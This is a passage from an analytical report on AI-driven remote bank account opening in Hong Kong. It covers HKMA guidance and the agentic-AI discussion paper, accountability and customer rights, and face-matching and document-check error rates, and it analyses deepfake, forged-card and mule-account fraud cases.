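Neither case concerned automated approval. They show that the HKMA penalises weak systems, but give little idea of how it would treat a sound system that made one bad mistake. Because penalties can come long after the breach, a bank may have to explain in 2033 why its software opened an account in 2026, after the manager has left and the vendor has replaced the model several times.

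### The October 2026 guidance

On 15 October 2026 the HKMA issued its *Supervisory Guidance for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, which replaces the 2019 High-level Principles. Its nine principles fall into three groups: accountability, resilience and trust, or "ART". The Standard reported that resilience means systems are secure and robust and "fail safely", while trust covers fairness, transparency, explainability and privacy. HK01's *金管局推動銀行業負責任應用AI 將就代理式治理監管框架作諮詢* adds that the new document gives boards and senior managers stronger guidance on putting governance into practice.

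Each group applies fairly directly to account opening. Accountability requires clear ownership, which the threshold shared by three departments lacks. If the liveness check stops working on a Sunday night, a system that fails safely refers Ms Wong's application or asks her to try again, while an unsafe one treats the missing result as a pass. Explainability means the bank can reconstruct why the system approved the impostor. This is easy with a simple approval rule but harder with a language-model agent, because the reasons the agent writes down may not be what produced its decision.

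The guidance calls for human oversight, and it would seem to count if people approve the policy, test the software, sample its decisions and stop it when something goes wrong. As reported, the guidance does not require a person to approve ordinary accounts. Arthur Yuen, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, had said something similar three weeks earlier. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】金管局阮國恒：前沿AI風險不容低估* (2026), he told bankers that not every use needs automation and that the right degree of automation depends on the purpose of the process, its risks and the consequences of a mistake. He also wanted people to lead rather than merely take part.

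The industry's public reaction was friendly, as reactions to a regulator usually are. The Hong Kong Association of Banks welcomed the framework's clarity. Standard Chartered gave more detail in etnet's *【ＡＩ】渣打歡迎「ART」框架的推出，建構安全高效的金融生態圈* (2026), where the bank's regional compliance head described a human-oversight mechanism under which people with professional judgment make the final review and decision. She was speaking about the bank's use of AI in general, along with tests in which generative AI helped staff write reports on suspicious transactions, so the remark may not describe account opening. If it did apply to every retail account, the bank would have no autonomous approval.

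The HKMA drew on its Generative A.I. Sandbox, a controlled programme in which 20 banks and 14 technology firms had just tested 27 uses. One of these, a fraud system for remote customer checks, shortened account opening by about 40%. That time saving does not support removing human sign-off unless the bank also knows how many impostors got through.

Breaking one of the nine principles is not an AMLO offence, but after a wrong approval the HKMA could use the guidance to judge whether the bank's controls were adequate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *From Principles To Practice* (2026) describes a wider trend of regulators wanting evidence that controls work, even in places without an AI-specific law. Monthly error figures, and a record of what the bank did when they got worse, would be much better evidence than a board minute approving an "AI accountability framework".

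### The proposal on AI agents

The HKMA expects AI agents to need more than this. It published its *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector* for comment on 2 November 2026. The paper contains preliminary views and does not create, change or interpret obligations, so a bank cannot rely on it as permission.

Before publication, the HKMA named three ideas that the paper would explore:

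- **Intent-anchored accountability.** Responsibility would be tied to what the bank intended an agent to do. Presumably the bank would record the agent's purpose and limits in advance and then answer for both the instructions and any departure from them.
- **A register of material agents.** The bank, or possibly the HKMA, would know which important agents are running.
- **Effective intervention.** People would have a practical means of stopping or correcting an agent.

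The first idea helps with some wrong approvals more than others. Suppose the bank's stated intent is to open accounts for standard-risk Hong Kong residents. If the agent opens one for a foreign minister's son after finding his name on a list, it has exceeded its authority, and this is immediately clear from the record. If it opens the impostor's account, it has done what the bank intended but been deceived. Stated intent is no reason to excuse the bank in that case, because the bank chose how much evidence the agent needed. The idea also works only if the statement is precise, since almost any decision would fit "open accounts quickly and safely".

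If an agent fails at one bank, a register would help the HKMA find the others that use it. The register might miss much automated approval, though, because a bank can automate approval without using an agent. Stopping an agent protects later applicants but doesn't affect accounts that are already open. A bank also needs to be able to freeze a wrongly approved account and find others that the agent approved on similar evidence.

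The paper also raises the question of whether the industry needs a central register of trusted agents or a "know your agent" standard modelled on customer checks, as The Standard (2026) reported. At the same time, the HKMA launched Project SAGE to explore uses of AI agents in finance and the safeguards they need. According to The Paypers' *HKMA launches Project SAGE and agentic finance group*, the project covers use cases, agents' identity and authority, technical standards, and legal questions that include liability and consumer protection. Many of its examples involve payments and shopping, but the work on identity could also apply to account opening. If Ms Wong's own AI assistant applied for her account, the bank would need to know that she had authorised it, and the existing check on people who act for a customer was not designed for software.

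Banks have reason to want answers soon. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reported in November 2026 that 13% of financial institutions in an HKIMR survey already used AI agents and another 56% planned to. More than 70% were interested in exploring them within three to five years for account opening and due diligence, or for monitoring transactions and detecting fraud. Interest is weak evidence of adoption, but it suggests that the HKMA is consulting about a realistic possibility.

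Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reported that the industry's early response to the paper was favourable but that smaller banks could have difficulty with model governance. A small bank that buys an agent remains responsible for it but may have nobody who can challenge the vendor's test results.

Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, published a more detailed response in Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* (2026). The HKMA's paper already proposes disclosure to customers, human assistance and review, and traceability. Thornhill also wants to test whether a customer can identify an important ground for the agent's action, investigate it, and get a reasoned reply from someone who can act on what they find. Thornhill uses an invented loan application to show why a simple recheck may not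 be enough. In one version, the agent mistakes a customer's freelance income for transfers between her own accounts, and a reviewer corrects the error from ordinary bank records. In the other, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes the income, and the customer wants to know why the rule exists, which rechecking the calculation would not explain.

The same distinction applies when a bank refuses an account. An applicant who shares a name with a sanctioned person needs someone to correct the mistake, while an applicant excluded under the bank's acceptance policy needs someone to explain that policy. Thornhill reports no trial with a bank or its customers. Fraud control also makes it harder to disclose the reasons for refusing an account than for refusing a loan. For example, a notice that the liveness check failed because of the lighting around the jaw would help a deepfake maker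 more than an honest applicant.

### Answering for decisions that nobody reviewed

Statements by two regulators can look inconsistent. Raymond Chan, the HKMA's executive director for enforcement and anti-money laundering, told the Asian Financial Forum 2026 that AI applications now sometimes make decisions. If the HKMA finds problems with a bank's internal controls, he said, it will never accept the excuse that the machine caused them (The Standard, 2026). In November, Julia Leung, chief executive of the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which regulates securities firms, said that human review of every intermediate step is unrealistic. A bank might reasonably ask how it can be fully responsible for a decision when its staff cannot review every step.

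Raymond Chan was talking about who is responsible after a control has failed, while Leung was talking about where people should focus their attention while the system is working. Banks have always had to deal with both questions. No director reads every account application that clerks approve, but the bank is still responsible for the clerks. Chan was also speaking of problems with internal controls, so he did not promise to punish every mistake a machine makes. In the same speech he urged banks to move fast and told them that "standing still is definitely not an option", which suggests he did not want a person to recheck everything.

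Leung's remark also supports autonomous approval less than it first seems. The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026) reported that the SFC wants to preserve human accountability and oversight throughout the workflow, partly because agents can compound errors over several steps. Reading Ms Wong's card, matching her face and screening her name are intermediate steps, and opening the account is the last. A bank that accepts Leung's point could still have a person check that last step, which is a natural place for a human check if there can be only one. Leung was talking about securities firms, 30% of which already used agents in the SFC's survey of 20 large financial groups, and her remark doesn't bind the HKMA.

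A manager who must answer for every machine decision has an incentive to have a junior employee approve each application, even if the employee has 20 seconds per file and no realistic chance of spotting a forgery. The bank then has a signature for its records but very little extra protection. Raymond Chan's warning should also discourage this, since a nominal review is a weak control, but to detect it the HKMA would have to look at how long reviewers spend on each file and how often they refuse.

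Hong Kong's Financial Secretary, Paul Chan, said in November 2026 that AI agents may carry out tasks, but regulatory responsibility stays with the financial institution that deploys them (Now財經, *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任*, 2026). The bank can decide how much to automate, but it bears the consequences. This arrangement is reasonable for an ordinary customer, provided that the penalties for weak controls exceed what the bank saves by keeping them weak.

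### What customers can demand

The HKMA's consumer-protection principles apply to customers who deal with any kind of AI. The HKMA first issued them for "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" on 5 November 2019, a few days after the High-level Principles, and attached them to a later circular (HKMA, 2024). A bank's board and senior management are responsible for all decisions the technology makes, and the bank may not use a "black box" as an excuse for failing to understand its model. The bank must validate the system before launch and keep reviewing it. It must not unreasonably deny customers basic banking services, and should consider how comfortable they are with digital technology. Reports of the October 2026 guidance mention only the High-level Principles as replaced, so the consumer principles appear to remain in force.

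In its 2019 guidance, the HKMA included one provision on human intervention in automated decisions. It asks banks to allow intervention where necessary to avoid irresponsible lending, for example when a decision carries a higher risk or has a larger effect. A current account without an overdraft involves no lending. The HKMA therefore considered the need for human intervention but did not extend the provision to account opening.

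The HKMA (2024) went further in its circular on generative AI. During the early stage of deployment, it wants a human in the loop who retains control of the decision and checks that the output is accurate. Banks should, as far as practicable, let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for human intervention, and should otherwise give them a way to request a review of the decision. Shen's *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks to avoid bias* describes the guidelines as non-binding and addressed to consumer-facing applications.

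Whether the circular covers account approval depends on the software. The HKMA defines generative AI as technology that creates new content, such as text or images. That excludes face matchers and simple approval rules but includes an AI agent that reads the file and writes a recommendation. The prudent reading is that the circular applies to such an agent, because a decision on whether Ms Wong gets an account affects her far more than a chatbot does. A bank could argue that the agent is not customer-facing because it works behind the scenes.

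The "early stage" has no fixed end. A bank's first agent with the power to open accounts would be new to that bank, so the bank should expect to keep a person in the loop until it has results of its own. This applies even though 90% of financial institutions in the HKIMR survey used generative AI or planned to, which might suggest that the sector has moved past the early stage.

The Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance gives customers enforceable rights, but unlike European Union law, it does not restrict significant decisions made by machines alone. Ms Wong therefore cannot object to an automatic refusal merely because no person took part. She can ask the bank for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which it must normally provide within 40 days, and ask it to correct anything inaccurate. The data may include her risk rating, since the ordinance covers recorded opinions about a person.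 The bank can withhold information if disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, and it may often want to use this exemption in account opening.

The Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), who enforces the ordinance, has published a voluntary guide, *人工智能 (AI)：個人資料保障模範框架* (2024). Under the guide, an organisation first assesses the risk of an AI system and then chooses a matching level of human oversight, with a human in the loop for high-risk systems. Its examples of potentially high-risk uses include real-time biometric identification and automated financial decisions based on creditworthiness. Account approval is not quite either of these, but it combines a face check with access to a financial service. A bank that classified it as low-risk would need a good explanation, so the guide is probably the strongest official argument in Hong Kong for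 keeping sign-off on ordinary accounts. By November 2026 the PCPD had issued guidance on agentic AI, which Lewis Silkin's *Managing AI Risks In The Hong Kong Workplace* (2026) lists among the sources that emphasise meaningful human oversight.

A refused applicant's position is therefore mixed:

| Request | Can the applicant expect it? |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the refusal | Generally yes, under the HKMA's expectations, but the reasons may be brief |
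| A second look at the application | Yes, by asking the bank to re-examine it |
| Review of the AI's decision by a person | Only where the generative AI circular applies, and then as guidance and not as a statutory right |
| A copy of personal data, and correction of errors | Yes, by law, subject to exemptions |
| The model, its thresholds or its fraud rules | No |
| Whether the bank reported a suspicion to the authorities | No, and telling the applicant could be an offence |
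| The account itself | No, though the bank should not refuse basic services unreasonably |

The real Ms Wong, whose name is on the impostor's account, may not know the account exists until the police call. She never became the bank's customer in the ordinary sense, but the bank holds false information about her. The privacy ordinance requires the bank to take all practicable steps to keep personal data accurate, and she can demand a correction. If the bank broke the ordinance and this caused her damage, including distress, she can also sue for compensation. The bank can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, so the case would depend on how well it tested the software before letting it approve accounts alone.

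## How often document and face checks are wrong

The best face-matching software rarely makes a mistake when it compares two good photographs. Document-checking software has done much worse in independent tests. Document errors are the more serious weakness for autonomous approval, because an impostor who puts his own photograph on a forged card will pass the face check.

### How a face match produces a score

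When Ms Wong applies, the software finds the faces in her selfie and on her card, then crops and straightens both. A neural network converts each face into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on photographs of many people so that it produces similar templates for the same person and dissimilar ones for different people.

The software then measures how similar the two templates are. One common method treats them as vectors **a** and **b** and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

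*s* = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The score *s* is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The bank accepts the match if *s* is at or above a threshold *T*.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the two possible errors in terms of that threshold:

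- The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that score *T* or higher.
- The false non-match rate is the share of pairs of the same person that score below *T*.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. Suppose glare on the card brings Ms Wong's score down to 0.58, while an impostor who looks like her scores 0.61. With a threshold of 0.6, the bank rejects Ms Wong and accepts the impostor. It rejects both at 0.65 and accepts both at 0.55. No threshold gets both cases right, but a better photograph of the card might raise Ms Wong's score above the impostor's, so that a threshold between the two scores would work.

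A bank usually chooses a tolerable false match rate and uses the score threshold that produced this rate in testing. The score is not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean that the two faces are 90% likely to belong to one person. NIST adds that score scales differ between developers and often between versions of the same product. After a software update, the old threshold may therefore let in more impostors.

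Both rates describe a single comparison. If the app allows three selfies, fewer genuine customers will fail in the end, but an impostor also gets three chances. A bank comparing suppliers should check whether each one quotes error rates per comparison or per application.

### What NIST's tests found

NIST's one-to-one evaluation is open to any developer and runs all year. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same low false match rate, then measures how often the algorithm fails to match two images of the same person. The results below are from October 2026, when NIST's summary listed one algorithm for each of 451 developers. They come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by Neurotechnology, which sells face recognition and took part in the tests.

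| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots taken at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border webcam | 1 in 1 million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with the head turned at least 45 degrees further in one picture | 1 in 1 million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
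| Two border webcam pictures | 1 in 1 million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border webcam and unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Picture quality affects face-matching errors more than the time between pictures does. A gap of twelve years makes almost no difference to the best algorithm, but its error rate is more than ten times as high with kiosk pictures taken without an operator as with border webcam pictures, even though NIST allowed ten times as many false matches in the kiosk test. Many of the kiosk cameras pointed down at people's faces, and some left part of the face out of the picture.

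A bank may not have bought the best algorithm. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported that the Onfido algorithm from Entrust, an identity-checking company, ranked 178th on visa and border photographs in January 2026, up from 289th for the previous version. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that in NIST's next update, an Iris ID algorithm ranked 112th on pairs of border pictures, with a false non-match rate of 1.08%. That is about four times the best rate in the table. A bank learns very little from a supplier's claim that its software is "NIST-tested" unless the supplier also names the algorithm, the test and the result.

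### Selfies against cards

None of NIST's six tests compares a phone selfie with a photograph of an identity card. Ms Wong's selfie should be better than a kiosk picture in some ways, since she can hold the phone level and try again. But the light may be poor, and a camera held close to the face distorts it. The portrait on her card is small, has security patterns printed around or over it, and sits beneath a reflective surface. A bank therefore can't use either the 0.14% from the visa test or the 13.17% from the kiosk test to predict its own app's error rate.

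The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a test much closer to account opening, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. In it, 1,632 volunteers used three models of smartphone, and 16 commercial systems compared their selfies with genuine US state identity documents. According to Paravision's company announcement, *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, the minimum standard allowed a false non-match rate of up to 5% and a false match rate of up to 0.05%. The stricter goals were 1% and 0.01%. DHS also limited how often a system could fail to process a picture.

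Ten of the 16 systems in the RIVR tests met every minimum requirement, and only five met every goal. Three systems wrongly rejected more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A researcher at the test site suggested that configuration or difficulty processing the images might explain high rejection rates. Some systems failed at an earlier step because they could not properly crop the face from the identity document. Taking and processing the selfie caused no such difficulty.

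The five systems that met the goals were also good at rejecting random impostors. In nearly 8 million comparisons of different people, Paravision counted 26 false matches by its own system and between 60 and 146 by the other four. The highest error rate was about 1 in 55,000 comparisons.

The goals for face matching are the same as the limits in SP 800-63A-4, the part of NIST's digital identity guidelines that covers how US federal services check who someone is. Those limits are a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. For document checks, Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the guidelines recommend keeping errors under 10%. These figures don't bind banks in Hong Kong, but a bank that has to justify its own threshold can use them as a benchmark, and it would need a good reason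 to accept higher error rates.

NIST allows one false face match in 10,000 but, according to this account, nearly one document error in 10. The looser document limit presumably reflects what the products could do.

### Whether the card is genuine

Document-checking software first identifies the type of document, because the features it should look for depend on the design. It then checks the layout, such as the typeface, the spacing and the position of the portrait, and whether the details agree with each other. A Hong Kong identity card number ends in a check digit calculated from the characters before it, so software can spot many invented numbers, although a careful forger can calculate the correct digit too.

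Security features such as holograms are harder to fake but harder to see with a phone camera, even with the extra lit photograph that Citibank asks for. Software can look for signs that the camera is pointing at a photocopy or a screen, but it can't check the card by touch or against a lamp, as a branch clerk can.

Data on a chip gives much stronger evidence. A modern passport's chip contains the holder's details and portrait, protected by the issuing government's digital signature. If the app can read the chip, it can confirm that nobody has altered the data, and the face matcher can use the digital portrait instead of a photograph of the printed one. The bank still needs the face match, because the chip check does not show that the person holding the passport is its owner. Hong Kong's identity card also has a chip, but Mox and Citibank describe scanning or photographing the card, which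 means the software checks an image instead of the chip's data.

DHS got poor results when it first tested document checks on such images, in an earlier programme called the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. It withheld the detailed figures to avoid helping fraudsters, but Vemury of DHS said "the error rates were quite large", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. The type of document, the state that issued it and the phone all affected accuracy.

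In the 2025 rally, seven systems examined genuine documents and forgeries that DHS obtained with help from its own investigators' laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that only one system met all the minimum standards. Five accepted too many forgeries, and four rejected too many genuine documents.

Individual systems failed in different ways. One rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another met the DHS minimum by accepting just under 5.7% of forgeries, but failed the separate standard for system errors. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of forgeries, so it was more likely to accept a forged document than a genuine one.

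Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports similar results, with nearly half of the systems performing no better than chance. It describes a test of more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. Microblink sells document checks and has an interest in making its competitors look bad, but the published error rates support the general point.

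Most applicants to Hong Kong banks hold the same identity card, which makes checking easier because a supplier can tune its software to one design instead of dozens. But organised forgers can also concentrate on that design. There appears to be no published independent test of document-checking software on the Hong Kong card, and until there is one, a bank should be suspicious of a supplier's claim of near-perfect accuracy. Verification through iAM Smart avoids much of this problem.

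### What the rates mean for 100,000 applicants

Suppose 100,000 genuine customers and 200 impostors apply to a bank in a year. Its face matcher has a false non-match rate of 1% and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which are the limits in SP 800-63A-4. Each person gets one attempt, and each impostor uses the genuine card of a randomly chosen stranger.

The matcher wrongly stops 1,000 genuine customers (100,000 × 0.01). It is expected to accept 0.02 impostors (200 × 0.0001), or about one every 50 years. About five in six of the people who fail would be genuine, so the bank should not treat them all as fraudsters.

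The document check would wrongly reject more genuine customers than the face match. At a 10% error rate, the upper end of the NIST recommendation, it would reject 10,000 out of 100,000 genuine customers. At 0.6%, the rate of the most lenient DHS system, it would reject 600, but that system also accepted almost one in seven forgeries.

The figure of 0.02 is weaker support for autonomous approval than it looks, because it depends on impostors picking cards at random. A criminal can choose a card whose owner looks like him. DHS measured the effect of this by comparing people of similar age, sex and race, and the false match rate on the median system was 11 times higher. Only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable rate against such impostors, according to Biometric Update, and Paravision said three met the stricter goal. Shufti, another of the five that met the ordinary goals, reported 50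 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people. It called this strong resistance, but that rate, 1 in 5,000, is twice the goal.

An impostor with many stolen cards can improve his odds further by checking his face against the photo on each one. Suppose he has 1,000 cards belonging to people of his age, sex and race, and each has an 11 in 10,000 chance of matching him. The chance that at least one will match is 1 − (1 − 0.0011)^1000, or about 67%.

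He can also put his own photograph on a forged card instead of using the stolen portrait. The face matcher then compares two pictures of the same man and correctly returns a match, so its false match rate no longer affects the result. Of the two checks, only the document check can stop him.

| What each of the 200 impostors does | Assumption | Expected acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a random stranger's card | False match rate of 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 |
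| Uses the card of someone of similar age, sex and race | 11 times higher | 0.22 |
| Searches 1,000 such cards for one that matches | The same rate for each card | About 133 |
| Puts his own photograph on a forged card | Face matcher accepts 99%, document check accepts 5.7% | About 11 |

The first three rows assume that the stolen cards pass the document check. The third row is possible but unlikely, because few criminals will have so many suitable cards, and they would also need face-matching software that scores people much as the bank's does. The fourth row requires only a competent forger. With the DHS system that accepted 13.8% of forgeries, the expected number rises from 11 to 27.

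A blended portrait that resembles two people can also let an impostor pass the face comparison, and fake video can let one pass the selfie check. In all these cases, the bank's loss depends on what impostors do, which the bank cannot predict from a false match rate measured on random strangers.

### Who is affected most

A false non-match rejects a genuine customer, while a false match accepts an impostor and harms the person being impersonated. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the two errors also have different causes.

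False matches occur mainly because two faces are similar, and they occur even with excellent photographs. An algorithm may give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, for example because its developer trained it on too few faces from the first group. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) ran 18.27 million images through 189 algorithms and found such a difference in most of them. False matches were more common among women than men. They were also more common among East Asian people than Eastern Europeans, but some algorithms from Chinese developers reversed this.

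False positive rates can still differ greatly between demographic groups. In an example that NIST published in December 2025, one algorithm produced about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The algorithm was searching a whole database rather than comparing a selfie with one card, and the database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave it more chances to be wrong. Adjusting for the difference in numbers would still leave a gap of very roughly 60 times. With another algorithm in the same example, no group had more than three times the rate for Eastern European women, so a bank can avoid much of the problem by choosing its software well.

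This matters a great deal in Hong Kong, where most applicants are East Asian. A supplier may set the threshold to give one false match in 10,000 across a worldwide set of faces. If the rate among East Asian women is 10 times higher, a random impostor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching Ms Wong, and a deliberate lookalike has a better chance. The bank should set the threshold using faces like those of its own customers. If this means raising it, the software will reject more genuine customers from every group, including groups in which false matches were already rare.

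False non-matches depend much more on the picture. NIST's examples are poor lighting on dark skin, overexposed pale skin, and a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. In Hong Kong, South Asian and African residents applying in a dim room would probably fail more often than Ms Wong. An app can reduce these failures by checking the light before it takes the selfie. No Hong Kong bank appears to publish refusal rates by age or ethnicity, so any estimate of who is refused more often must rely on these general causes.

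Old photographs seem to cause older people less trouble than one might expect. In NIST's mugshot tests, the median false non-match rate rose only from 0.44% to 0.61% when the photos were taken at least 12 years apart. The liveness check may be a bigger obstacle. Paravision says DHS found higher error rates among older users on some active systems, which ask the customer to perform an action such as turning their head. Paravision sells passive liveness checks, which require no such action, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. At HSBC, applicants over 75 have to go to a branch anyway.

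For holders of foreign documents, the document check is more likely than the face check to cause a refusal. A Hong Kong bank may see thousands of local identity cards for every driving licence or identity card from a particular foreign country, so its software has processed fewer examples of the foreign design, and staff may take longer to notice that the software is failing on it. Someone with a chip passport could fare better than a local applicant if the bank's app reads the chip. Ethnic minority residents who hold a Hong Kong identity card should not face the difficulty with foreign documents, although poor lighting may still affect their selfies.

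## Deepfakes, injected video and mule accounts

Criminals who plan their applications succeed more often than random strangers do in tests. They look for the weakest check, try again after a refusal, and keep using whatever works. In the cases Hong Kong police have made public, forged cards got through far more often than faked selfies. Accounts that real people had sold or lent to criminals handled much more money than accounts opened in stolen names.

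### Which check stops which fraud

A deepfake is a picture or video that AI has made or altered to show a convincing face. A criminal can display one on a screen in front of the camera, feed it into the verification software as video, or print it on an identity card. Each method requires a different check, so a bank that buys "deepfake detection" needs to ask which methods the product covers.

| Fraud | What happens | Check that should stop it |
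|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | The criminal shows the camera a photograph, a mask or a recording | Liveness check |
| Injection attack | The criminal feeds false video into the software in place of the camera's image | Injection attack detection |
| Altered document | The criminal changes the portrait or details on a card | Document check |
| Mule account | A real person applies with a true identity and lets criminals use the account | No identity check |

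A liveness check looks for signs of a picture or mask, such as a lack of depth or the edge of a screen. Injected video may contain none of these signs, so injection attack detection also examines where the video came from and whether someone has tampered with the app or phone.

Neither check helps much against an altered card, because an impostor who has put his own portrait on it can take an honest selfie.

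### Police cases with altered faces

In August 2023, police announced six arrests in what RTHK (2023) reported as Hong Kong's first case of fraudsters using face-swapping to borrow in other people's names. According to Lo's *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate*, the group had eight stolen identity cards and used AI-generated images to imitate their owners when lenders asked for a live selfie. It made at least 20 loan applications this way, and one, for HK$70,000, succeeded.

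The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* gives larger totals of up to 90 loan applications, four of them granted. The two reports are compatible if the other 70 or so applications did not involve a deepfake. The Standard also reported that the group opened 54 bank accounts, but this may be the number it applied for rather than the number it opened.

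In April 2025, police arrested eight people accused of pasting deepfake images onto identity cards that the owners had reported lost. Ma reported in *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications* that 30 of the 44 recorded attempts to open accounts succeeded and that criminals laundered more than HK$1 million.

In October, police arrested 22 members and associates of another group that had been active from September 2024 to April 2025. The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* reported that the group blended its members' features with the portraits on lost identity cards. According to The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*, the group sent 23 applications to seven banks and payment platforms and opened 19 accounts.

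| Police announcement | What the group faked | Attempts | Successes | Money involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Selfies | At least 20 loan applications | 1 | HK$70,000 |
| April 2025 | Portraits on cards | 44 account applications | 30 (68%) | Over HK$1 million laundered |
| October 2025 | Portraits on cards | 23 account applications | 19 (83%) | About HK$220,000 in loan and credit card applications; HK$1.68 million lost in 14 linked frauds |

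These percentages cover only groups that the police caught, and a lender can refuse a loan for reasons unrelated to the applicant's face, so they do not measure how often Hong Kong banks accept forgeries. But even in a biased sample, 49 successes in 67 attempts is a poor result for the document checks. If the selfies in the 2025 cases were unaltered pictures of gang members, a perfect liveness check would have passed them too.

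The cases also do not show whether human sign-off would have helped. Some Hong Kong banks have had staff check applications before opening accounts and others afterwards, and the police figures do not separate the two groups.

A better document check would help. The best system in the 2025 US tests, from Microblink, accepted 0.88% of forgeries and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. At that rate, about two of the 200 forgers in the earlier example would get through instead of 11. However, the test used American documents, and nobody appears to have published such a result for the Hong Kong card.

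### Checking against government records

Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told Ma that banks "have no way to verify all Hongkongers' faces". They can compare the selfie only with the portrait the applicant supplies, which may be forged.

The Hong Kong Government is working on a "Step-up Authentication" function for iAM Smart, according to *LCQ13*, its written reply to the legislature in June 2026. The function can read the chip in the identity card through the customer's phone, check the data against Immigration Department records in real time, and test the selfie for signs of a deepfake. An altered portrait on the front of the card should then be useless. The check should also expose a lost card if the records show that its owner has reported it.

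The HKMA plans to introduce the function for remote account opening first, with testing to start in 2026. It would address the method used in both 2025 cases, so a bank that wants to remove sign-off has good reason to adopt it first. In the same reply, the government calls banks' existing measures "effective", which is hard to reconcile with 19 accounts opened from 23 applications.

The function works only for customers who have registered for iAM Smart and agree to its use. More than 4.5 million people had registered by the end of May 2026, but the bank still needs another way to verify everyone else, including applicants with foreign documents. Criminals will probably switch to whichever verification method is weaker.

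Criminals may also have more identities to choose from. The Standard reported that the HKMA had received 18 reports in 2026 of bank customers' data leaking, all through outside service providers. The HKMA warned that fraudsters might use stolen identities to apply for financial services. Leaked details help a criminal complete the form, but they do not give him a card with a valid chip.

### Mule accounts

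The October 2025 group also used accounts that belonged to real people, which the police call stooge accounts. More than HK$190 million passed through 18 of them. The 19 accounts opened with altered cards were linked to loan and credit card applications worth about HK$220,000 and to fraud losses of HK$1.68 million, together about 1% of that sum.

The comparison is rough because a laundering total measures money passing through accounts and may count some of it more than once. Even if a bank had stopped every deepfake in this case, most of the laundering would still have happened.

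Mule accounts also make large frauds easier. The Star's *Hong Kong police arrest 139 linked to fraud syndicates, ‘mule accounts’* (2025) reported that one businesswoman lost HK$33 million in 40 transfers to such accounts. Hong Kong police recorded 43,212 deception cases in 2025, with losses of HK$8.1 billion, according to the HKMA's *Hong Kong Banking Sector 2025 Year-end Review and Priorities for 2026* (2026). No public figure separates money sent through mule accounts from money sent through accounts in stolen names, and the police do not keep a breakdown of how fraudsters misuse identities.

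Identity checks cannot stop a mule, because he really is the person on the identity card. If he has already agreed to sell the account when he applies, the bank may find another warning sign, such as a phone number that other suspicious applicants have used. If he opens the account honestly and decides to sell it two years later, nothing in the application could have revealed this to software or a human reviewer, so keeping human sign-off would not prevent it.

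The Hong Kong Police Force's *Cybersecurity Report 2025* describes feeding data from Scameter, the force's scam-warning platform, into banks' account opening and transaction monitoring to help identify suspicious accounts. A match with Scameter data would be a sensible reason to refer an application to a person. A first-time mule may have no match, in which case the bank has to rely on low initial limits and on monitoring after the account opens.

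### How laboratories test liveness checks

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing resistance to presentation attacks. Testers try to fool the system with different kinds of fakes, and also have genuine users go through the check. The standard uses two error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine.
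- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that the system rejects as attacks.

A laboratory should calculate APCER separately for each kind of fake. If it pools the results, hundreds of easily detected paper photographs could keep the overall rate low even when one mask fools the system every time.

The standard sets out how laboratories should measure and report errors, but does not set a general pass mark. iBeta, a US testing company, sets its own. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* explains that the company allows no successful attacks but often lets a product reject up to 15% of genuine attempts. A bank that chose such a product based only on its pass letter could turn away 15,000 of 100,000 genuine applicants.

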